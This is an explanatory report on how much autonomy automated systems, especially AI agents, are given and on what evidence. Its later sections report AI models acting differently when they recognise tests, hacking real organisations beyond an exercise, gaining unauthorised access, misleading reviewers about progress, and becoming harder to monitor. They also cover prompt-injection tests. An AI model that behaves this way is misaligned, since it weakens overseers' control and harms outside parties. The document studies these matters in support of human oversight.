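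The system still missed about one in eight people with the disease. This was tolerable because retinopathy usually develops slowly, patients repeat the test each year, and many people with diabetes were having no eye examination at all. The FDA limited the system to adults not previously diagnosed with retinopathy and to a particular camera.

For IDx-DR, a trial took the place of shadow mode, and the system then received full authority over one narrow decision. Doctors did not have to approve each result during its first months in clinics. This was possible because experts could establish the right answer for every patient, and the software stayed the same after the test. An AI that handles 191 medicines, and whose makers keep adjusting it, would need many such trials.

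### Trains without drivers

Railways have a scale much like the one for cars. It also has a grade 0, at which a driver relies on sight alone.

| Grade of automation | What the system does | What staff on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enforces signals and speed limits | A driver drives |
| 2 | Drives between stations | A driver starts the train, usually works the doors, and handles emergencies |
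| 3 | Drives with nobody in the cab | An attendant works the doors and handles emergencies |
| 4 | Runs the train, including the doors | None needed |

London's Victoria line opened in 1968 at what engineers now call grade 2 automation. Despite a good record, it has stayed at that grade and still has a driver in every cab. Kobe in Japan and Lille in France opened driverless lines without first running them for years with drivers. Kobe's opened in 1981, and Lille's, which needed no staff on board, opened in 1983.

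They could do this because they were building new lines. Engineers put the trains on viaducts or in tunnels, away from cars and pedestrians, and built doors along the platform edge so that passengers could not fall onto the track. A driver on an ordinary railway watches for people and obstacles. These lines had much less to watch for, so the machine did not have to recognise a child or a cyclist.

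The operators still had to show that two trains could not collide, that a train would not move with its doors open, and that passengers could get out after a fire or breakdown. Stopping is usually safe on a closed track, so engineers design the signalling to stop any train it loses contact with. Under modern standards, the most critical functions must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. As with aircraft, engineers have to support such a figure mainly through analysis and careful development. They then test the complete line by running trains without passengers.

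For Paris's Line 14, which opened without drivers in 1998, engineers also used mathematical proof to check the software that keeps trains apart. Proof suits this job because engineers can state the main requirement exactly: two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track. Nobody has defined good driving on a city street as exactly.

A closed track does not protect passengers from every fault. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors. The operator put drivers back on the trains for about three months while it corrected the design.

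A railway that cannot close off its track has more reason to automate in stages. Rio Tinto's iron-ore trains in Western Australia travel hundreds of kilometres and cross public roads. In 2017 the company ran them automatically with drivers on board as monitors, and it began regular driverless service in 2018, after the rail regulator approved it. Closing the track can therefore replace some of the evidence that operators of other machines have to gather in service, but only if the machine can do its job within a closed area.

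### Weapons that must fire quickly

A missile can reach its target before a person has worked out what it is, so armies and navies have long used defensive weapons that can fire automatically. The US Army's Patriot system is one of them. Its radar tracks objects in the air and its computer classifies them, for example as aircraft or ballistic missiles. The crew can approve each launch, or let the system fire by itself while they watch and try to stop mistakes.

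During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both of its crew. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a radar-seeking missile. British investigators found that the criteria for this classification were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they lacked communications equipment that could have given them a wider view of the airspace.

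Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it without hurting anyone. On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, who had worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew readied their launchers without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched.

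In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance in Iraq. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties there, while the Patriots had engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. The system's designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation would be disastrous. In Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly, so a tendency to fire quickly was much more dangerous. The task force wanted operators to have more control over the system's main actions.

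The Patriot's ability to intercept missiles did not show that it would avoid shooting down friendly aircraft. It shot down two in 41,000 coalition flights, or about one in 20,000. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, testers would need about 60,000 realistic flights without a mistake, more than the coalition flew in the campaign. Many coalition flights never came near a Patriot, so the rate per encounter was higher and somewhat easier to detect, but the Army would still have needed thousands of encounters.

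Peacetime exercises can't produce many encounters that combine failed radios, tired crews and real enemy missiles. An army could run a battery in shadow mode, with no missiles loaded, and record how it classifies passing aircraft. As with shadow flights of a rocket's destruct system, this would mainly measure false alarms, and it would not show how the system copes with an enemy trying to deceive it. Even evidence from combat can become outdated because enemies change their tactics, and secrecy keeps much of it from outside reviewers.

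The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. That judgment may mean deciding in advance where, when and against what the weapon may act.

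Under the 2023 text, senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. They look for realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, safeguards against unintended attacks, and a design that keeps the weapon within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must stop or request instructions. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission or surroundings can require another review, so these rules give new software more weight than California's driving permits do.

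The two reviews resemble the gates in other fields, but the directive sets no number of trials and no maximum failure rate. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The directive also exempts some weapons from that review, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment. The exemption appears to cover the automatic mode of the Patriot, the kind of system that killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

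## How much autonomy do AI agents get, and on what evidence?

An AI agent is a program, usually based on a language model, that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks. Agents can now work on software for hours unattended and run errands for consumers. The developer and the user usually decide how much authority an agent gets, and they don't need a permit like the ones California issues for driverless cars.

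According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the self-driving company Nuro leaves Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to run research overnight. A team at Adobe uses it to build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries. People at both companies still review the finished code, so the agents are not allowed to approve their own work.

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended its personal agents, called Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot may act without a request, for example by noticing that an internet bill has gone up and looking for a better deal. If a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now cheaper, the Dot can check the shop's price-match policy, but it needs the user's approval before it starts a refund request. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI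 agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that American subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet.

### Permission settings

A developer can make an agent ask before each action, make it ask only before certain kinds of action, or let it run freely within limits. Claude Code offers all three, and users can switch between most of its modes with a keystroke. The main ones, from Anthropic's *Permission modes*, are:

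| Mode | What the agent may do without asking | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly read files | The user must approve most edits, commands and network connections |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder | The user must approve most other commands |
| Plan | Research the task and write a plan | It can't edit the code until the user approves the plan |
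| Auto | Most things | A second AI model reviews actions and blocks risky ones |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Explicit bans and a few built-in checks |

A human is in the loop in manual mode but at most on the loop in auto mode, because the second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions. It blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, affect systems it doesn't recognise, or seem to come from hostile instructions in something the agent has read. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.

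OpenAI makes more use of categories. When an agent tries to act through a connected app, the user can refuse, allow the action once, or allow future low-risk actions on the same account, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Some personal accounts also offer "always allow". Workplace agents ask by default before any action that changes something, such as sending or deleting a message. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business*, this default can sometimes be changed to "never ask" or to a custom rule for particular actions.

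Users can also run an agent in a sandbox, which cuts it off from other files and networks. A sandbox works like a narrow operating domain, since it limits the damage even if the user approves a bad command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

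The median turn took about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. It did not jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that people were giving more freedom to models they already had.

Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. The news site The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures more sceptically, saying that these users "don't intervene much more often".

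The interruption rate doesn't resolve this, because people interrupt for many reasons. In 32% of cases they wanted to add technical context or correct something, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody's trust had changed. Claude Code also started new users in manual mode, so some may simply have been adjusting the settings to their taste.

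Agents got less supervision on harder work. Among agents that other companies built on Claude, a human had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where approving every step becomes impractical. Across all tasks, 73% of actions appeared to have a human in the loop. Another measure, irreversibility, applied to an apparent 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 of the nearly one million actions sampled, though some may have been tests. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for involvement are probably lower.

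### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding exercise. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers had become complacent within one session, as researchers have found other supervisors do.

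The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a human to the classifier would have raised the total only to 943. This is strong evidence against relying on a stream of routine approvals. People pay more attention to larger decisions, judging by the 39% of Claude's plans that users reject.

The classifier's advantage may be smaller in real work than in the experiment. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. An obviously dangerous command is also easier for a classifier to catch than one that would do harm only in a particular project. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks designed to find the classifier's weaknesses, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

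Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also don't include how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

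Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack the agent. In auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. By the zero-failure formula, 720 independent attempts would rule out a success rate above about 0.4%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and if the repeats added no new information, the limit would be about 4%. The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model, and a real attacker could tailor them to the current one.

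Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August, and Anthropic later extended it to interactive sessions on every plan. For many users this adds a check, because 25% of interactive sessions had been starting in bypass mode. Auto mode also automatically returns the agent to asking for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress. That gives the decision back to people who often approve without reading, although they may look more carefully at a request that follows a series of blocks.

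Cursor, another maker of programming tools, uses a similar reviewer. Cursor's *Auto-review* reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats that use it are interrupted at least once. People should find rarer requests easier to take seriously, but it would take a test like Anthropic's to show that they do.

Users had some reason to trust Claude Code with more freedom. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But people who approve commands without reading them learn little about whether the agent can be trusted with more authority, so their growing confidence is weak evidence for granting it.

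### Five roles for the user

Permission settings differ from product to product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, based on the user's role, that could apply to any agent. It treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, so a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user at every step.

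| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works, and asks for advice | Gives feedback and can pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it is stuck or an action needs approval | Approves or refuses, and supplies things like passwords |
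| 5 | Observer | Does everything | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

For example, if the user wants a report on the economic effects of generative AI, a level 1 agent suggests searches and summarises what the user finds. A level 4 agent does the research by itself but asks the user for passwords and checks the report's format with them before writing it. A level 5 agent delivers the report without consulting the user.

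Feng and his co-authors also proposed autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, arguing that the agent stays at or below that level. This body could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, and would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though minor updates could go through faster.

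Such a certificate would show how much an agent involves its user, not that it is safe at that level. It would also have to cover the user's settings. Someone who revises Claude Code's plan and then switches to auto mode moves from consultant to approver within minutes. This kind of change led the Defense Science Board to reject a single level for a whole vehicle.

Feng and colleagues suggest setting an agent's level by the least help it needs from a user to succeed often enough at a set of tasks. The agent would first try the tasks alone, then with increasing help. This fits awkwardly with their main argument, because the test measures what the agent can do alone, while the certificate is supposed to limit what it is allowed to do. The proposal has not been put into practice.

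### Levels tied to evidence

Engineers at ExxonMobil have applied the distinction between capability and permission to working systems. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates an agent on two five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows. The capability level is the upper limit for the allowed level, which reviewers then lower until they find the risk acceptable, taking into account whether people can undo the agent's actions.

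One of their agents finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could carry out whole repairs unsupervised, but a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data, so a person approves the important steps. Another agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. These cases show that a company can use the method, but Zheng and colleagues report no incident rates that would show whether it prevents harm. They also do not specify how many tasks an agent must complete successfully to earn a higher level.

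In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) set out a scale of autonomy for programming agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended, and tie each level to measurements. To edit code without approval at each step, an agent would have to keep the share of unchecked work below a set limit. It would automatically drop a level if its results got worse, for example after a model upgrade.

Khan and K S, the two Intel engineers, have built a prototype of the part that records the evidence, but not the part that would grant or remove authority. They tried it on 45 sessions from one developer and estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit. In 58% of the cases where the agent marked a to-do item as complete after an edit, no check had run in between. For agents that build on one another's work, Khan and K S want at least 95% of completed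 items to have passed a check. The prototype records only that a check ran, not whether the code passed. The rates may be very different for other developers.

*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most complete sequence of gates, for agents that make maps from satellite images after disasters. It turns the five user roles into successive levels of autonomy. An agent would first take repeated tests that include questions it should decline to answer. It would then replay past emergencies, work in shadow mode during live ones, and produce maps under normal quality control. It could do minor tasks alone only after that, and it would lose a level if it failed.

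No agent has formally passed even the first gate, partly because existing tests don't measure the right things. Of 12 published sets of tests that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed, only one repeated its runs and three included unanswerable questions. None measured whether an agent's confidence matched its accuracy. In one set, GPT-4o, an older model, chose the right tool in 68% of steps but correctly answered only 10% of questions about optical images. Newer models may do much better, but the example shows why success at individual steps is poor evidence for letting an agent finish a task alone.

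Two other proposals have not been put into practice. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) would sort an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose and those it may never take. A hospital agent could read a patient's chart and draft discharge instructions, but never sign the discharge order. Developers would have to retest these limits after every model upgrade. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages of autonomy that an agent would earn by demonstrating reliability, but sets no thresholds. The paper illustrates the idea with an email agent and states that this is not an evaluation.

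### Who grants the next step

In aviation, a manufacturer has to convince a regulator before aircraft with a new automatic function can carry passengers, and Utah's AI office must approve each new stage of its acne pilot. Anthropic gathered the evidence for auto mode, decided it was good enough and changed the default itself. Any user can still choose manual mode, and an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

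There are good reasons to leave many of these decisions to developers and users. A developer can study millions of sessions and correct a fault within days, while a regulator would struggle to review every update. Users know what is at stake in their own projects and can usually reverse a bad edit to code. Anthropic also argues against laws that would require a human to approve every action. Most testers in its later experiment approved the dangerous command, which supports this argument.

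But developers also profit from autonomy. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the wider release of Dots as a move against a competitor. A company can misjudge how severe a failure in its own product would be, as Boeing did when it assessed MCAS. An agent can also harm people who never chose it, such as customers whose data it leaks. Anthropic paid outsiders to test auto mode, which improved its evidence, but they had no power to stop the change.

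Company safety frameworks also depend on evidence, mainly of danger. Feng and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat a model's ability to complete certain long tasks on its own as a sign of higher risk. A model that does well on these tests may therefore need stronger safeguards, whereas a car that does well on California's roads can gain more authority.

State laws rely heavily on these frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they review risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively within the company. New York will also require published frameworks from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the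 Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws focus on catastrophic risks. Neither they nor any federal law sets a general safety record that an agent must achieve before it may send emails or change code without approval.

Outsiders often can't check the evidence. Arora and colleagues cite a survey of 30 deployed agents in which the developers of 25 had disclosed no internal safety evaluations and 23 agents had no known third-party testing. Some of those developers may have tested carefully in private, but their customers have no way to know.

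## Does a good record justify more autonomy for general AI systems?

A good record justifies a bigger job only if several other things are also true. For an AI agent, the argument for promotion rests on six premises:

- The system that receives the new authority is the one that earned the record.
- The tests and tasks in the record resemble the new job.
- The system behaves the same whether or not people are observing it.
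- Its failures are limited, reversible and independent of one another.
- Its supervisors can tell good work from bad.
- Someone is able to refuse the next step.

A Mars rover's planner or a certified autopilot satisfies most of these, but a general AI model, which attempts almost any task its users can describe, satisfies none of them fully. Its good record still supports some additional autonomy, but less than the same record would support for a narrower machine.

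### Frequent new models

An autopilot lands in fog with the software that regulators certified, but AI developers replace whole models within months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. By mid-November, Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1 and then Mythos 5.2.

A new model can be harder to supervise even if it behaves no worse. Developers often look for trouble in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Supervisors who catch one model's mistakes by reading its chain of thought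 may therefore miss mistakes made by the next model.

Successive models share much of their training, so an earlier model's record is some evidence about the next one. But someone can accept that record and still doubt the next model. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judged most models of the time "pretty well aligned", meaning that they mostly behaved as people intended, but was still very worried about future ones.

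### Training and tests that don't carry over

Clear-weather landings were good evidence about how the autopilot would land in fog because it followed the same radio beams in both conditions. Nobody can say as precisely what a language model relies on. Its developers train it on examples of good behaviour and hope it will also behave well in situations the examples don't cover. Lindsey writes that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

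OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar result for a model trained on documents that depict misaligned AI. The model did worse on questions close to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agent work, it made little difference whether the documents depicted aligned or misaligned AI. These early results come from one model and one technique. They are partly reassuring, because the bad examples had as little lasting influence as the good ones.

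When a model fails a test, its developer can train it on similar cases. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, a research review on the forum LessWrong, warns that this can suppress the unwanted behaviour in the test without reducing it in audits the training didn't cover. The model then scores better without being safer, and the test is no longer a good measure of its safety.

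The review reports better results from teaching models why some behaviour is right. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from acting. Training can therefore carry over to a different task, but a good score alone doesn't show whether it has. An outsider reviewing a system's promotion to more autonomy would also need to know how closely the training resembled the test.

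### Behaviour under observation

Perseverance's software behaves the same whether or not engineers are watching, but machines that behave differently under test are not new. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, which researchers helped to expose by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that function deliberately, whereas a language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

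In one UK government test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Models' awareness of being tested has misled developers before. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 once scored 0% for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it had recognised them as tests.

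Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes behaviour. Airline pilots know when they are in a simulator, and regulators still accept the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same despite such awareness. Anthropic has published a related measure, for which investigators examined a model's internal activity during automated audits. An AI judge then rated whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice.

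| Model | Share of audits in which test awareness affected a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema points out, Anthropic does not report how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without this information, nobody knows how far to discount a good result. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure but recognises 900 of them as tests. The zero-failure formula rules out failure rates above about 0.3% if all 1,000 count, but only those above about 3% if the 900 are excluded.

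A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In UK AISI's July evaluation, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in Anthropic's general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

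UK AISI's researchers then recreated the evaluation inside a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, if the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its answers about harm were therefore poor evidence of what it would do. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

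Newer models behaved better in this work. According to the news site XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they were aware of the evaluation. An improvement due to training would be a reason to trust the newer models more, but one due to awareness would be very weak evidence of how they would behave in use.

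### Failures that reach other people

Unlike a rover's mistakes on Mars, the UK AISI incident affected people who had nothing to do with the test. The 9 runs out of 43 don't indicate how often this happens to ordinary users, because the task was to hack and the safeguards were off. They do show that a system's faults can have effects outside the domain its operators intended.

Operators are sometimes wrong about where that domain ends. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the testers had mistakenly connected it to the open internet.

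Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and staff found the fourth case, from January 2026, in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious. This is good evidence that such incidents are rare in the material searched. But the January incident was missing from the record for about seven months. A run counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure, and a failure in a computer log is much easier to miss than a car crash.

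Failures of AI models are not independent either, because every copy of a model has the same flaws, and thousands of copies may be working at once. Driverless cars share software too, but each car can hit only what is near it, while an agent can act on any system it has access to. A second model from another company may be a poor backup, because Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several providers. Engineers try to rule out shared causes of failure in an airliner's duplicate channels, but nobody has ruled them out for a pair of AI models.

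Judging by Anthropic's usage figures, most of what AI agents do is easy to undo. A good record is therefore a good reason to let them edit code but a poor reason to let them send payments, because the record includes very few actions that are hard to undo.

### Judging the work

The Orbital Express team could compare the path of a robotic arm with a prediction. Some AI work has an equally clear standard. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, in other models. Public tests showed whether a method worked. The agents' best methods also worked on larger models and in a separate audit, and they beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

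That is a strong case for letting AI do more of this work. Chen and colleagues chose the task partly because a test decides the result, and they cite a warning that an automated researcher could be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement would miss its errors. Choosing which safety research to pursue is such a task. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, that gap is barely larger than chance could explain. In November, Wang found that newer models did no better, with two scoring near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

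Baig and colleagues estimated that people would agree with the experts 77% of the time, so human judgement of these proposals isn't very consistent either. A supervisor also usually sees a finished report rather than the work behind it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems sometimes convince AI reviewers that they have made progress when they haven't, and that the reviewers' ratings can be a surprisingly poor guide to actual progress. A long series of approvals from such reviewers would reflect how persuasive the reports were as much as how good the work was.

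### Who can refuse the next step

California's DMV could bar Waymo from freeways without the company's consent. Outside reviewers of AI models have had much less power. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers worked only from that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators who have access similar to that of employees. This gives them better evidence, but not the authority to stop a release.

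A developer can also hold back from its own next step. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

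These delays shrink Anthropic's lead over its competitors, who are often only months behind. But Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Amodei calls the measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company can therefore end them when it likes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had asked in September whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slower race could also benefit the company in front, which doesn't make the proposal wrong but is a reason to let someone else decide when Anthropic may proceed.

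### What the remedies repair

Narrow permissions limit the harm a failure can do. After its incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted agents' internet access, and began to monitor tests as they ran. It resumed most testing about two months later, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Tight limits work even if nobody understands the model, provided they are actually in place, which they were not in the four incidents Anthropic investigated. They help less with deciding whether to give an agent more autonomy, because that usually means loosening the limits, and a good record inside a sandbox doesn't show how the agent will behave outside it.

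Continuous monitoring reduces reliance on tests because supervisors can watch the agent in real use and stop it before it causes harm. It also helps keep failures limited. Developers commonly have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. This makes the premise that failures are independent more important, because both models may misjudge the same situation. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

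Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are also weakening, some faster than they expected. Lindsey's team is working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity instead of its words. If these monitors work, they would partly replace the evidence developers lose when a model stops writing out its reasoning.

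Developers can account for changes to a system by retesting it after each one. They can rerun thousands of automated tests on a new model within days, which no aircraft manufacturer can do with test flights. But the results are only as informative as the tests, and a more capable model may recognise more of them as tests. Anthropic has made its automated audits more realistic for this reason, and has added 70 scenarios. Its staff have also checked whether the audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company, and found that they can if the sabotage is overt. Planting a known fault is a good way to learn whether a clean result is meaningful, but this test doesn't show how well the audits would detect a subtler fault.

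Formal proof helps people judge a model's work without having to judge the model itself. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to be extremely slow. Proving that the core of one operating system, seL4, was correct took 20 person-years.

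A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it doesn't matter which model wrote the proof or whether the model had detected that anyone was watching. If the code being verified changes, the AI can write a new proof. JPL took a similar approach to the routes Claude planned for Perseverance. In both cases, the model can do much of the work while people rely very little on its record.

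Each proof covers only the property that someone chose to state. For example, the proofs for one library for RISC-V chips show that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. They do not cover larger inputs or show that the library does what its users want. For many tasks given to agents, such as answering a customer's complaint or choosing a research project, nobody can state the right result precisely enough for a proof. A proof about a program also does not show how the model that wrote it will behave in the future.

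### The proposed waiting period

Letting a new model help build its successor is the hardest increase in autonomy to justify, because the work is difficult to judge and a mistake could carry over into later models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a legally required wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, between training a significantly more capable model and using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work.

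Other fields have spent very different lengths of time between steps:

| Step | Time | What people did in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital Express, from stops between commands to none | Up to 4 months | Compared each operation with a simulation |
| Perseverance's planner, from first trial on Mars to regular use | 5 months | Ran two longer trials and a full rehearsal |
| Landing in thicker fog, under older European rules | 6 months per stage | Flew the aircraft type in milder conditions |
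| Waymo on freeways, from employees to the public | 22 months | Carried employees without a driver |
| Acne prescriptions in Utah, first stage | At least 4 weeks | Had doctors approve every prescription |
| AI helping to build the next model, proposed law | 60 to 90 days | Would not use the new model for this work |
| The same step, Anthropic's current practice | 14 days | Does not use the new model for this work |

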